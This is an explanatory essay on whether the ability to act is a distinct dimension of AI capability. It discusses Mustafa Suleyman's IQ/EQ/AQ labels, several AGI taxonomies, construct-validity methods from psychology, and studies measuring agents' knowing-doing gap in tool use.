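# Is the ability to act a separate dimension of AI capability?

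## The claim that acting is a separate ability

People often compare AI systems by kind of ability, and one common division is into knowledge, social skill and action capability. Knowledge is what a model can state or apply correctly when asked. Social skill is the ability to read other people's states and intentions and respond effectively. Action capability, or the ability to act, means being able to reach a goal in an environment by choosing a series of actions and adjusting to their results. Examples include booking a flight on a website and finding and fixing a fault in a large program.

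Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and became chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2024, divides AI capability into IQ, EQ and AQ, where AQ stands for "actions quotient". These names, borrowed from human testing, suggest that a system has a certain amount of AQ just as a person has a certain IQ. But "acting" may only be a convenient heading for tasks that take many steps, and a system may succeed at them for the same reasons that it succeeds at everything else. If acting is a distinct ability, a system with mediocre exam results could be very good at operating other people's computers, and nobody would know until they measured it. Otherwise, exam results already provide most of the information about how well a system can act.

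### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It generates sentences by repeating this process, each time adding a likely piece to the end of the text. Developers produce such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a huge collection of text well, then adjusting them further with examples of good answers or with rewards. Suleyman (2024) recalls telling his six-year-old nephew that an AI was a clever piece of software that had read most of the text on the open internet and could talk about anything. That description is fair but incomplete, because such a program outputs only text (or, in newer versions, images and sound).

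An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. Suppose the task is to book a table for four on Friday. The model receives the request and a description of a web page, and it writes a line meaning "click on the date field". A second program carries out the click and adds a description of the changed page to the model's text. The model then writes its next line. If the new page shows that the restaurant is full on Friday, a good agent tries another restaurant or goes back to the user. Suleyman described Microsoft's own agent, which was still experimental, in similar terms to Bloomberg (2025). He said that it types into the browser, clicks on buttons and opens new tabs, and that it "doesn't always get it right".

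The second program is part of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Kantrowitz's interview *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, from the April 2025 launch of new features for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, contains a good example. Copilot browsed the web inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the user's real one) and stopped at a few key points to get the user's permission. The virtual machine and the permission stops are not part of the model, so changing them may change how many tasks the same model finishes.

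Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model needs hardly any harness to answer exam questions, but it needs one for an agentic benchmark, where tasks take many steps and depend on feedback from an environment. Every score on an agentic benchmark therefore measures the model and the harness together.

### What Suleyman put under the three labels

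In his April 2024 TED talk, Suleyman used the labels IQ, EQ and AQ to forecast what personal AIs would be able to do. He predicted that they would have "near-perfect IQ", meaning they would be endlessly knowledgeable and soon reliable as well. They would also have exceptional EQ, which he described as kindness, support and empathy. IQ and EQ together would already put a tutor, a doctor and a lawyer in everybody's pocket, but AQ, the ability "to actually get stuff done in the digital and physical world", would bring a larger change. He did not propose a way to measure any of the three.

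He explained the labels that October, on stage with an investor. In the transcript, Madrona's *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat* (2024), IQ covers factual accuracy, retrieving information from documents and following instructions. EQ covers fluid and empathetic conversation, by voice and in text. AQ covers using tools, communicating with other AIs, and reasoning before giving an output. A second conversation from the same month, Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?* (2024), contains his fullest account of IQ and EQ. IQ there is the accuracy, speed, comprehensiveness and relevance of an answer, plus access to current information. EQ is the "delivery vehicle" for that answer, meaning its tone and style, the questions the system asks in return, and how far it adopts the user's way of speaking.

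These are a product builder's categories, and they don't separate abilities cleanly. A model that reasons through a mathematics problem before answering hasn't interacted with any environment, yet its reasoning would count as AQ on the Madrona list. Two AIs that bargain with each other on behalf of their owners are clearly using social skill. Speed depends heavily on hardware, and access to current information comes from the harness. If each label were turned directly into a test, the tests would overlap in what they measure.

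Memory does not fit under any of the labels, and Suleyman gave it a place of its own, as the "missing piece that loops all of those together". The remark had a practical background. Copilot, as GeekWire noted in its report of the talk, kept nothing from one session to the next. An assistant like that cannot use last week's facts or keep to the tone that a user likes, and it certainly cannot carry an errand over several days, so a lack of memory holds back all three quotients at once. Suleyman expected very good memory within 18 months, by which he meant good retrieval from arbitrary documents more than perfect recall. He tied it to a definition of intelligence that he set beside the usual one of generality: the ability to focus on the right thing at the right time, as a brain sends a task to the part that suits it. (He did not keep memory in that place. By the spring of 2025, in the interview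 with Kantrowitz, remembering how to pronounce a user's name had become one of the details that make up emotional intelligence.)

### His own qualification

Immediately after introducing AQ at the Madrona summit, Suleyman said he could see little difference between the domain of actions and those of text, image, audio or video. He called it "fundamentally the same problem space" and said that with enough data it would probably bring the same kinds of returns. He considered it a very open question whether the data would come from simulation or from existing records. He told Masters of Scale that he had in mind recordings of long series of actions that move from browser to desktop to phone, which developers would then use to train a model by example.

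In the loop described above, an action such as "click on the date field" is text that the model produces. Training can make that text more likely in the right circumstances, just as it can make a correct date or a polite phrase more likely. The man who popularized the label AQ did not claim that acting relies on a separate mechanism.

His view is still compatible with acting being a separate ability. People learn chess and French with the same brain, presumably by much the same processes, yet many strong chess players speak no French. His condition about data even suggests that acting is separate. If acting needs its own recordings, a developer who gathers a great many of them might raise a model's action capability while leaving its knowledge roughly where it was. "The same problem space" is a claim about how the learning works, and he did not address whether the things learned rise and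 fall together.

In later interviews he used the label less and stressed the qualification more, though none of the remarks described here retracts his claim. With Kantrowitz he still spoke of IQ and EQ, but called the third ability simply "actions". He put it at the stage that language models had reached with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, when they were buggy but breathtaking when they worked. In December 2025 he told the Moonshots Podcast (2025) that AI had moved from recognising things to generating them, and that a sequence of perfect generations, one at each time step, would produce actions. He added that agents "don't really work yet". He favoured money as a measure of progress, and asked which model would first turn $100,000 into a million. That result would mix all three abilities, since making money also takes knowledge of a market and some skill with customers. According to a summary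 in Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), his February 2026 interview with the Financial Times covered the meaning of AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence in medicine.

The December remark implies that an agent will complete a task if it gets each step right. In 2024 Suleyman told Masters of Scale that getting actions to work 50 to 60 percent of the time was great but that they had to reach about 99 percent. Suppose a task has 20 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and errors at different steps are independent. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* then finishes the task with probability *p*²⁰. It needs a *p* of about 0.97 to finish 55 percent of such tasks and about 0.9995 to finish 99 percent, so a gap of three percentage points on single steps becomes a gap of 44 points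 on whole tasks. A single step looks much like an exam question, so on this picture AQ is IQ applied over many steps rather than a separate ability.

The assumption that one wrong step ruins the whole task is doubtful, because real agents can land on the wrong page, notice, and go back. If two agents are equally accurate on single steps, the one that recovers better from errors will finish more tasks, and its exam results may not reveal this advantage. If any part of acting is a separate ability, recovery from error is a good candidate.

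### Four senses of "separable"

Others have kept the distinction between knowing and acting. According to The Hornet's *Special Edition*, a business commentary from autumn 2026, AI has met the target of reasoning and synthesizing knowledge but has a long way to go in acting in the world. Judging the two separately assumes that they are separable. Whether they are depends on what "separable" means, and people who disagree about AQ often mean different things by it.

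| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | Can one define one ability without the other? |
| Statistical | Do scores on the two vary apart across models? |
| Predictive | Do action scores add information that other scores lack? |
| Causal | Can training change one and leave the other? |

Being able to define an ability separately is weak evidence that it is a separate ability. Driving on Tuesdays can be defined without mentioning driving on Wednesdays, yet nobody concludes that these are two abilities. A separate definition is still useful, because a muddled one spoils every later test. The definition of action capability at the start of this section is separate, at least in theory, because it depends on an environment and its feedback. Suleyman's October list does less well because he included reasoning in it.

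Testing for statistical separability requires scores of both kinds from many models, and the usual methods look for a small number of hidden factors that could account for all the scores. The predictive sense is stricter. Scores can vary independently by chance, since a benchmark rarely gives the same result twice, and chance variation doesn't help predict anything. To test for predictive separability, a researcher can fit a rule that predicts models' scores on a new many-step task from their knowledge and social skill alone, then add their scores on an older agentic benchmark and check whether the predictions improve for models not used to fit the rule. Comparing finished models is not enough to test the causal sense. A researcher has to train one model in one ability and measure both abilities before and after. The answer may also depend on which ability is trained, since practice at acting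 might leave knowledge unchanged while new knowledge improves acting.

Two abilities can be separate in one of these senses but not in another, as an invented example shows. Four models, P, Q, R and S, score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a knowledge benchmark and 20, 30, 40 and 50 on an agentic benchmark. The two abilities are conceptually separable because they have separate definitions. They are not statistically separable, because each model's action score is exactly its knowledge score minus 20. For the same reason, the action scores add nothing to a prediction that already uses the knowledge scores. All four models also do much worse on the agentic benchmark, which is roughly the pattern that Suleyman observed in 2024 and The Hornet in 2026. A single underlying ability could produce this pattern if the knowledge benchmark had easy questions and the agentic benchmark had hard ones.

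Now the developer of S trains it further on recorded browser sessions. Its action score rises from 50 to 65, while its knowledge score stays at 70. The two abilities were causally separable all along, but the four original scores did not show it. Those scores lay on a straight line because each developer had spread its budget across everything, so a bigger budget improved both abilities. The pattern came from how companies build models, and it could stop holding as soon as one company trained its model differently.

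The error can also run in the other direction. Suppose one copy of Q runs in a harness that allows a hundred steps, and an identical copy runs in a harness that stops after ten. Both score 50 on knowledge, but the first scores 30 on the agentic benchmark and the second scores 15. With enough pairs like this in the data, agentic scores would vary separately from knowledge scores. Anyone who read the scores without knowing which harness was used would mistake the gap for a difference between two models.

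## Define the ability to act

Acting is easy to define on its own, but harder to define as part of a full list of the abilities an AI system might have. Such a list also includes planning, memory and perception, so the people writing it must decide what counts as acting once those are listed separately. Several groups have tried to draw up such a list since 2023, and they put acting in quite different places.

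The broadest list comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental research body. Its *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) compares AI with human skills on nine scales, for policy makers in education and employment. Three more lists come from attempts to define AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well and how widely they perform. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists give to people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names ten mental faculties that a general system should have. The 2023 and 2026 papers both came from Google DeepMind and have three authors in common. The fifth list is the five levels of AI that OpenAI described to its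 staff in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as they appeared in a document that Bloomberg had reproduced.

| Source | What counts as action | Where it stands | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Handling objects; robots carrying out tasks | Two of nine scales: manipulation and robotic intelligence | An ability (manipulation) and a compound (robotic intelligence) |
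| Morris and colleagues | How much a system does without a person | Six autonomy levels, kept apart from capability | A degree of permission |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Planning, adapting to feedback, moving a pointer | Spread over reasoning and speed, two of ten domains | Pieces of other abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | Motor control, computer control, tool use | A branch of "generation", one of ten faculties | A narrow ability to execute |
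| OpenAI, in Axios | "Systems that can take actions" | Third of five levels | A stage of development |

The entries in the last column can overlap. An assistant may have a skill, need five other skills to use it, and lack permission to use it. Only the dispute between ability and compound bears on whether acting is a separate dimension. Permission and stage can hide an ability or be mistaken for one, so they need to be dealt with first.

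### Permission and stage

Morris and colleagues sort systems on a grid of performance and generality. They measure performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as half of them, and an "expert" one at least as well as 90 percent. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system performs that well. They rate autonomy separately, on six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert, and as a fully independent agent. A more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose the level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, also reads the scheme as using autonomy to describe how people and systems interact, not as a condition of capability.

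Copilot stops to ask for permission, and without those stops the same model would finish more errands alone. How much a system does by itself is therefore a poor measure of what it is able to do, because a company can restrict a capable system or let a weak one act without asking.

Autonomy depends on ability as well as permission. Morris and colleagues add that the top three levels may work well only if the system knows when to ask for help and can model what people think and feel. A designer who grants autonomy is therefore assuming that the system has some ability, which still has to be specified. Their use of the word "agent" can also confuse readers, because they reserve it for the fully independent system at the top of the list, while developers also use it for systems with very little independence. Usage varies enough that the OECD compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape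 and its conceptual foundations* (2026) and mapped the features they share.

OpenAI's levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that can aid in invention) and organizations (AI that can do an organization's work). According to Quartz, a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent acts on a user's behalf for several days. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar sequence, placing agentic AI (from 2024) between generative AI and a "cognitive" AI that does not yet exist.

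The ladder "first talk, then reason, then act" describes how companies have built products out of language models, but the order isn't necessary. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of 2018, pursues a goal through a long series of moves and adjusts to each of its opponent's replies, so within board games it meets the definition of action capability. Morris and colleagues list it as superhuman and narrow. It cannot hold a conversation or answer questions, which shows that acting can exist without knowledge in that sense. The claim about AQ is more interesting because it concerns acting across many environments, and nobody has a system that can do that without any such knowledge.

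### A faculty of its own, or several working together

One view is that the ability to act is a separate faculty, which a system can have more or less of while everything else about it stays the same. The other view is that "the ability to act" is just a name for what planning, memory, perception and self-monitoring produce together.

Burnell and colleagues come closest to the faculty view. Their faculty of generation covers the production of outputs. One branch, action generation, includes controlling a body, controlling a computer through key presses and mouse movements, and using tools. They argue that producing an output well can be "at least partly decoupled" from deciding which output to produce, and they use "generation" only for the former. The claim is clear, but it covers little of what acting requires. A model that could press any button on a screen but couldn't work out which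 one to press would have excellent action generation and still fail at tasks such as booking a table. For many agents, execution is easy because the model only has to name a button and the harness finds it. Execution is harder when the model must give the button's position on the screen. Hendrycks and colleagues include a test of that skill, which they call pointer fluency and classify under speed.

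Other faculties in the DeepMind framework cover the rest of action capability. Burnell and colleagues put planning and flexibility under executive functions, the abilities that steer behaviour towards a goal. They put noticing and correcting errors under metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They also describe problem solving, a composite faculty in which a system understands the problem, retrieves what it knows, splits the problem into smaller goals, plans a sequence of actions and carries out the plan. With feedback from an environment added, this description matches action capability almost word for word. So in the one list with a faculty named after action, what Suleyman called AQ looks more like a combination of faculties than a single one.

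Burnell and colleagues offer the ten faculties as a hypothesis that is not based on scores. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework and a public competition to build the missing tests.

Human psychology supports the faculty view better. Burnell and colleagues note that people can learn skills through practice independently of learning facts. They cite, among others, Cohen and Squire, who in 1980 described patients with amnesia who could still learn and retain a skill. Psychologists also have a large statistical theory of human abilities, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), based on factor analysis, the usual method of looking for hidden factors behind test scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, which lists psychomotor ability and psychomotor speed alongside reasoning and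 knowledge.

Hendrycks and colleagues built their ten domains on this theory but left out its physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives a sensory and motor category half of the total weight. Whether such a taxonomy includes action depends a good deal on what its creators count as part of the mind.

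Neither choice tells anyone much about booking flights. Psychomotor tests measure the control of muscles, and a factor analysis can find only those abilities that the tests exercise. Most of the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues adapt are short: recall a sequence, solve a puzzle, move a pointer. The nearest thing to adjusting one's actions is what they call adaptation, in which the system works out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on its performance, and they count that as reasoning. A set of tests with no long errands in it could not have revealed a factor for errands even if people had one. The absence of action from their ten domains is therefore weak evidence that it is nothing distinct. (Social skill has no domain either. They put theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, under reasoning next to planning.)

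Two attempts at a full description of acting support the compound view. Akinrele and colleagues break sustained autonomous behaviour into five interconnected parts: keeping track of a changing situation, pursuing goals, self-monitoring, interacting with the environment, and learning. The OECD's experts say that acting as an autonomous agent in a natural environment means coordinating the whole range of human abilities, including language and social interaction.

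"Coordination" is an awkward word for the compound view. In a strict version of the view, a system's parts determine how well it acts, so two systems with equal planning, memory, perception and self-monitoring must be equally good at errands. In a looser version, systems also differ in how well they combine their parts, and Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that one has to look at the combining as well as the parts. But if the skill of combining varies from system to system and no test of the parts measures it, it behaves exactly like a further ability. Someone who holds the looser version therefore already accepts most of what a believer in AQ claims. The two sides disagree about whether systems that match on every part still differ in what they get done.

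Even the strict version needs a rule for combining its parts. Hendrycks and colleagues take a plain average of their ten domains, and on that basis GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, reaches 57 percent of the way to AGI while scoring zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets excellence in one domain hide the complete absence of another. The objection is especially important for errands. Suppose that an errand succeeds only if planning, memory, perception and self-monitoring all work, and that they fail independently. Each of System X's parts works 80 percent of the time. Three of System Y's parts never fail, and the fourth works 20 percent of the time. Both systems average 80 percent, yet X finishes 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, of its errands and Y finishes 20 percent. A researcher who compared only the averages might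 credit X with a talent for action, when X finishes more errands only because it has no part as weak as Y's fourth.

### Rebooking a cancelled flight

An example makes the positions easier to compare. A traveller in Lisbon learns at noon that her evening flight to Berlin has been cancelled. She has a meeting there at ten the next morning, so she asks an assistant that can use her email and a browser to deal with the problem. The table shows what each step mainly needs and which of the abilities listed by Burnell and colleagues it would fall under.

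| Step | Mainly needs | Place in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Find the booking reference in the airline's email | Knowledge | Language comprehension |
| Know what the airline owes her | Knowledge | World knowledge |
| Judge whether she would prefer a late connection or a dawn flight | Social skill | Theory of mind |
| Decide to keep the old booking until a new seat is certain | Knowledge | Planning |
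| Select the date, flight and seat on the website | Something further | Computer control |
| Notice that the website has reset the date to today | Something further | Error monitoring |
| Try another airline when the seat sells out | Something further | Error correction, cognitive flexibility |
| Talk an airline clerk into waiving the fare difference | Social skill | Negotiation |
| Check an hour later that the ticket has arrived | Something further | Prospective memory |

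Planning counts as knowledge here because a model can demonstrate it by answering questions. For example, an examiner could ask "Should she cancel the old booking before or after finding a new seat?", and the model could answer without using a website. By this standard, much of what people admire in a good assistant is knowledge.

Four steps need something further, and only one of them, operating the website, belongs to action generation. The other three depend on timing and alertness. Turning these three into exam questions makes them easier, because being asked reveals that there is something to check. A model that is shown the page and asked whether the date is right will probably see the mistake. On the errand itself, the wrong date is on the twentieth page among prices and advertisements, and nobody asks about it. Similarly, any model can say that one ought to make sure the ticket has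 arrived, but it is harder to think of checking at one o'clock, in the middle of something else.

The best candidate for a distinct ability to act is doing the right thing unprompted, at the right moment in a long sequence, after the situation has changed. Defenders of the compound view will answer that this is attention, memory and self-monitoring under strain, and they may well be right. But the claim that this ability is distinct is narrower than the same claim about "acting" in general, and a test could contradict it.

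The harness can also supply part of the ability to act. A timer that prompts the model at one o'clock takes care of the last step, regardless of the model's memory. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable anyway. They accept the odd consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Only the whole system matters to the traveller, but a timer that raises the score complicates the claim that models have an AQ of their own.

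The clerk example raises a different difficulty. Persuading him takes a series of moves towards a goal, each adjusted to his last reply, which satisfies the definition of action capability with a person as the environment. Negotiation is therefore both social skill and action, and no wording of the definitions can separate the two without excluding people from the environment. A system's tendencies can also obscure its abilities. An assistant that stops to ask the traveller about every page may be able to finish the booking alone. Burnell and colleagues sensibly treat what a system tends to do as separate from what it can do, but an observer who sees only the unfinished booking cannot tell which of the two explains it.

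### A million dollars as a definition

Suleyman's Modern Turing Test defines an ability by its outcome. The AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million, and has several months to do it, according to Morris and colleagues. (The original Turing Test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.) The tester only has to check how much money the AI made, and does not need a theory of the faculties involved. The challenge comes from a 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, in which Suleyman proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence" for AI that can accomplish complex, many-step tasks in the open world.

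Morris and colleagues like the test's emphasis on a long task that people value, which may resemble real life more than many benchmarks do. They also think the test is narrower than OpenAI's yardstick of economically valuable work, and they worry about an AI with profit as its only target. They place Suleyman's concept at their "competent" level of general AI, which means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. On their reading, the test measures broad ability, and they do not treat action separately.

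That reading looks right when one imagines an attempt. Suppose the AI decides to sell desk lamps. It has to know what the lamps cost to make, which safety rules apply and how tax works. It has to bargain with a factory, calm a customer whose lamp arrived broken, and persuade a payment company not to freeze its account. It also has to act, by placing orders, watching returns and dropping the model that doesn't sell. It could fail through lack of knowledge, by picking an illegal lamp, or through lack of social skill, by insulting the factory. Either way it wouldn't make the million, and it would be hard to tell from its bank statement which ability it lacked.

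A pass is ambiguous too. A system that stakes the whole $100,000 on a single fair bet with a tenfold payout will pass one time in ten without any ability. Repeated trials would reveal that it was gambling, but each would cost $100,000. The test might satisfy an investor, who cares about the million dollars, but it can't isolate an ability. No definition by outcome can do so when several abilities contribute to the outcome.

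### Browsers and robot arms

Suleyman's AQ combines digital and physical action as if they were one ability. The OECD ratings can help check this because they cover both robots and language models. Each scale has five levels, with level 5 representing full human ability. The OECD's experts put the best AI at about level 3 for language, for vision, and for knowledge, learning and memory, and at up to level 3 for creativity. They rate metacognition at 2 to 3, with agentic systems typically below 3, and social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence at 2. They give no single rating for problem solving. Language models can understand problems stated in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but the experts call them brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they can handle.

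The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they describe the AI of GPT-4o's time and are no guide to the level of today's agents. It planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and in its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* it lists updating as one of two priorities for that year. The way the scales divide up AI capabilities is more useful than the ratings.

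Physical action is covered by two scales, robotic intelligence and manipulation, but digital action has no scale of its own. Digital tasks appear instead as examples on the metacognition scale. Finding a file whose name has something to do with an eclipse and emailing it to Jason is a level 5 task there, because the assistant has to judge what counts as similar enough and whether it can get into the email system at all. Nearly all the difficulty lies in those judgements. A robot that has to cook a vichyssoise for lactose-intolerant guests and say how long it will take faces only a level 1 task, because the scale measures the demands on judgement and ignores how hard it is to cook with a robot arm. The physical scales do count that kind of difficulty. Cooking with whatever ingredients are available is level 4 on the robotic intelligence scale, and unloading a dishwasher is level 4 on the manipulation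 scale.

The evidence favours assessing execution separately for robots and software agents, but judgement together. A robot and a browser agent both have to notice that something has gone wrong and try another way. But a browser agent doesn't have to handle physical objects, and a web page usually stays the same while the agent decides what to do. Many of the tasks on the OECD's list of what current robots can't do involve elastic materials, tight spaces or objects that must be turned to a precise angle. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) proposes a separate five-stage scale for robots and makes real-time response one of its four core dimensions, whereas a few seconds' delay hardly matters when software rebooks a flight.

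The OECD's ratings can't show whether the ability to act is a separate dimension. Different experts wrote the scales, and the OECD acknowledges that some compare AI with average people and others with specialists, so the gap between a 2 in manipulation and a 3 in language isn't one step on a common scale. The scales also overlap. Robotic intelligence includes social interaction and ethics, so poor social behavior could keep a robot at level 2. Social interaction, in turn, includes having a body. GPT-4o gets a 2 partly because it has no body, and Sony's robot dog AIBO, which has a body but is weaker at social problem solving, also gets a 2.

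Above all, there is no digital rating comparable to the physical ones. Burnell and colleagues put motor control and computer control under a single heading, but that is only a choice of classification, and nobody has yet shown that systems good at one are good at the other. If one AQ covered both, an assistant that rebooked every flight perfectly would get a middling score because it has no arm, much as GPT-4o lost marks in conversation because it has no face. The definition of action capability refers only to an environment, so it allows for either kind. However, a score applies only to the environment in which it was measured, and a high score in a browser does not show that the system can handle physical objects.

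## Choose tests that isolate action

Showing that acting is a distinct ability requires a test that good agents pass and merely knowledgeable models fail. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with supposed abilities such as social intelligence, and they worked out criteria for such tests in the 1950s.

### Agreement and distinctness

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, require that scores on a test agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and that they agree less with scores on tests of different abilities. Agreement is measured by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. If a test meets both requirements, there is some evidence that it has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after.

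AQ could fail the requirement of distinctness, as a famous test of social intelligence did. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared that test with a test of "mental alertness". Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of his subtests so that memory, comprehension and vocabulary each measured both abilities. The three social subtests (remembering names and faces, sense of humour, recognising mental states) had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with alertness subtests that used a different method. Because the social subtests were slightly more correlated with alertness than with one another, Thorndike's data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate dimension.

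Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every test combines an ability with a method, and that the method can affect the score more than the ability does. In a 1937 study of laboratory animals that they cite, hunger measured in an activity wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus, but 0.87 with thirst measured in the same wheel. In tests of AI agents, the environment and the harness are part of the method.

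Several papers apply these ideas to AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks to see whether those assigned the same concept rank models similarly, and more similarly than those assigned different concepts. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that without both kinds of evidence, a benchmark score does not justify crediting a model with a general capability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) requires scores for theoretically distinct abilities to be uncorrelated, whereas Campbell and Fiske require only that they correlate less than scores for the same ability. The stricter requirement seems too demanding for language models, because their scores on most benchmarks tend to rise together.

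Knowledge tests usually consist of questions, while action tests always involve an environment, so if the two sets of scores diverge, the cause could be either the ability being tested or the testing method. A better comparison would measure both knowledge and action in each of two environments, such as a browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer).

| | Browser | Terminal |
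|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Look at a page and say what to click next | Read an error message and name its cause |
| Action | Rebook the flight | Repair the program |

Suppose the two action tests, rebooking flights and repairing programs, have a correlation of 0.7. A correlation of 0.5 between rebooking flights and naming the causes of errors would then count in favour of a separate ability to act, while a correlation of 0.8 would count against it. A stricter comparison uses two tests that both involve web pages. If rebooking flights correlates more strongly with answering questions about web pages than with repairing programs, what looked like skill at acting may be familiarity with browsers.

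### What a failed task leaves open

Most agentic benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded, so a failure is as hard to interpret as a failure on Suleyman's million-dollar test. For example, an agent might have to fix an online shop's program that charges some customers tax twice. It might not know that a standard function in the program already adds the tax. It might know this but infer the wrong cause. Or it might find the cause and write a correct fix, but save it in a file that the program never uses. All three attempts score zero, although only the last is clearly a failure to act. An examiner could have exposed the other two by asking the agent questions.

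Knowledge seems to account for some of agents' success. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks with up to 22 systems, found that a combined score from ordinary knowledge tests correlated with how often agents completed their tasks.

Successes can also mislead about an agent's ability to act. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents on scientific tasks more than 25,000 times. They had a language model label the steps in a sample of the runs, after checking that its labels largely matched those of human experts. In 68 percent of the labelled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The figure was 82 percent for procedural tasks such as setting up a simulation, and the best agents came close to full marks on some of those. If an agent can finish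 a task while ignoring its results, the task hardly tests adjusting to results, which is half of the definition of action capability.

One remedy is to choose tasks that need almost no knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and execution. The games still require reasoning, because an agent that explores diligently may misunderstand what it sees.

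### Asking first, then watching

A matched design isolates action more directly. A researcher gives a model the same problem in two forms, first asking what should be done and then having the model do it. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, it should fail both. The knowing-doing gap consists of the cases in which the model answers correctly but then does something else.

The researcher has to check each errand and count those where the model said correctly what to do but didn't complete it. Suppose a model says correctly what to do in 80 errands out of 100 and completes 50. Subtracting 50 from 80 gives a gap of 30. But if the model gave the wrong answer for 5 of the 50 errands it completed, then it completed only 45 of the 80 it answered correctly, and the gap is 35.

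Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied one of the smallest actions an agent can take, deciding whether to use a tool. They gave four small, freely available models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. Each model tried each problem ten times without tools. If it failed even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that problem. Then they offered the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether it used one.

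The models made the wrong choice on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and on 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. The direction of the errors varied by model and task. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 percent of problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to use a needed calculator on 39.0 percent. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B neglected its tool more often than it overused it, so a fixed bias towards tools can't explain its errors.

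Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model needed a tool, rather than relying on the model's own account of what it knew. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes a problem. They then traced individual problems through two of the models. In by far the most common error, the probe's prediction was correct but the model took the wrong action. When they used the probe's prediction to decide instead, Qwen3-8B's error rate on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent.

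The model evidently contained the information needed for a better choice, but it is more doubtful that it "knew" it needed a tool. The probe had an advantage, because Cheng and colleagues had trained it to recognise that need, while nobody had trained the model's choices against the same standard. They accept that this part of their evidence is only correlational. Their standard is also harsh, because it counts using a calculator for a sum the model would have got right anyway as an error. That mistake is harmless, and it makes up most of Qwen3-8B's errors in arithmetic. The cases where the model needed a calculator and didn't use one are better evidence of a gap.

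The same study also had models answer yes or no, before each problem, to whether they needed a tool. The answers were a poor guide to whether they actually needed one, but their tool use usually matched what they had answered. Qwen3-8B's didn't match on only 2.1 percent of arithmetic problems. However, asking the question changed its calculator use on 49.3 percent of those problems, compared with the original run, so the question and the task belong in separate sessions. A small gap between answers and tool use also doesn't always mean that a model judges its needs well. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it needed no tool for any of the factual questions and never used one, so it was perfectly consistent but often wrong.

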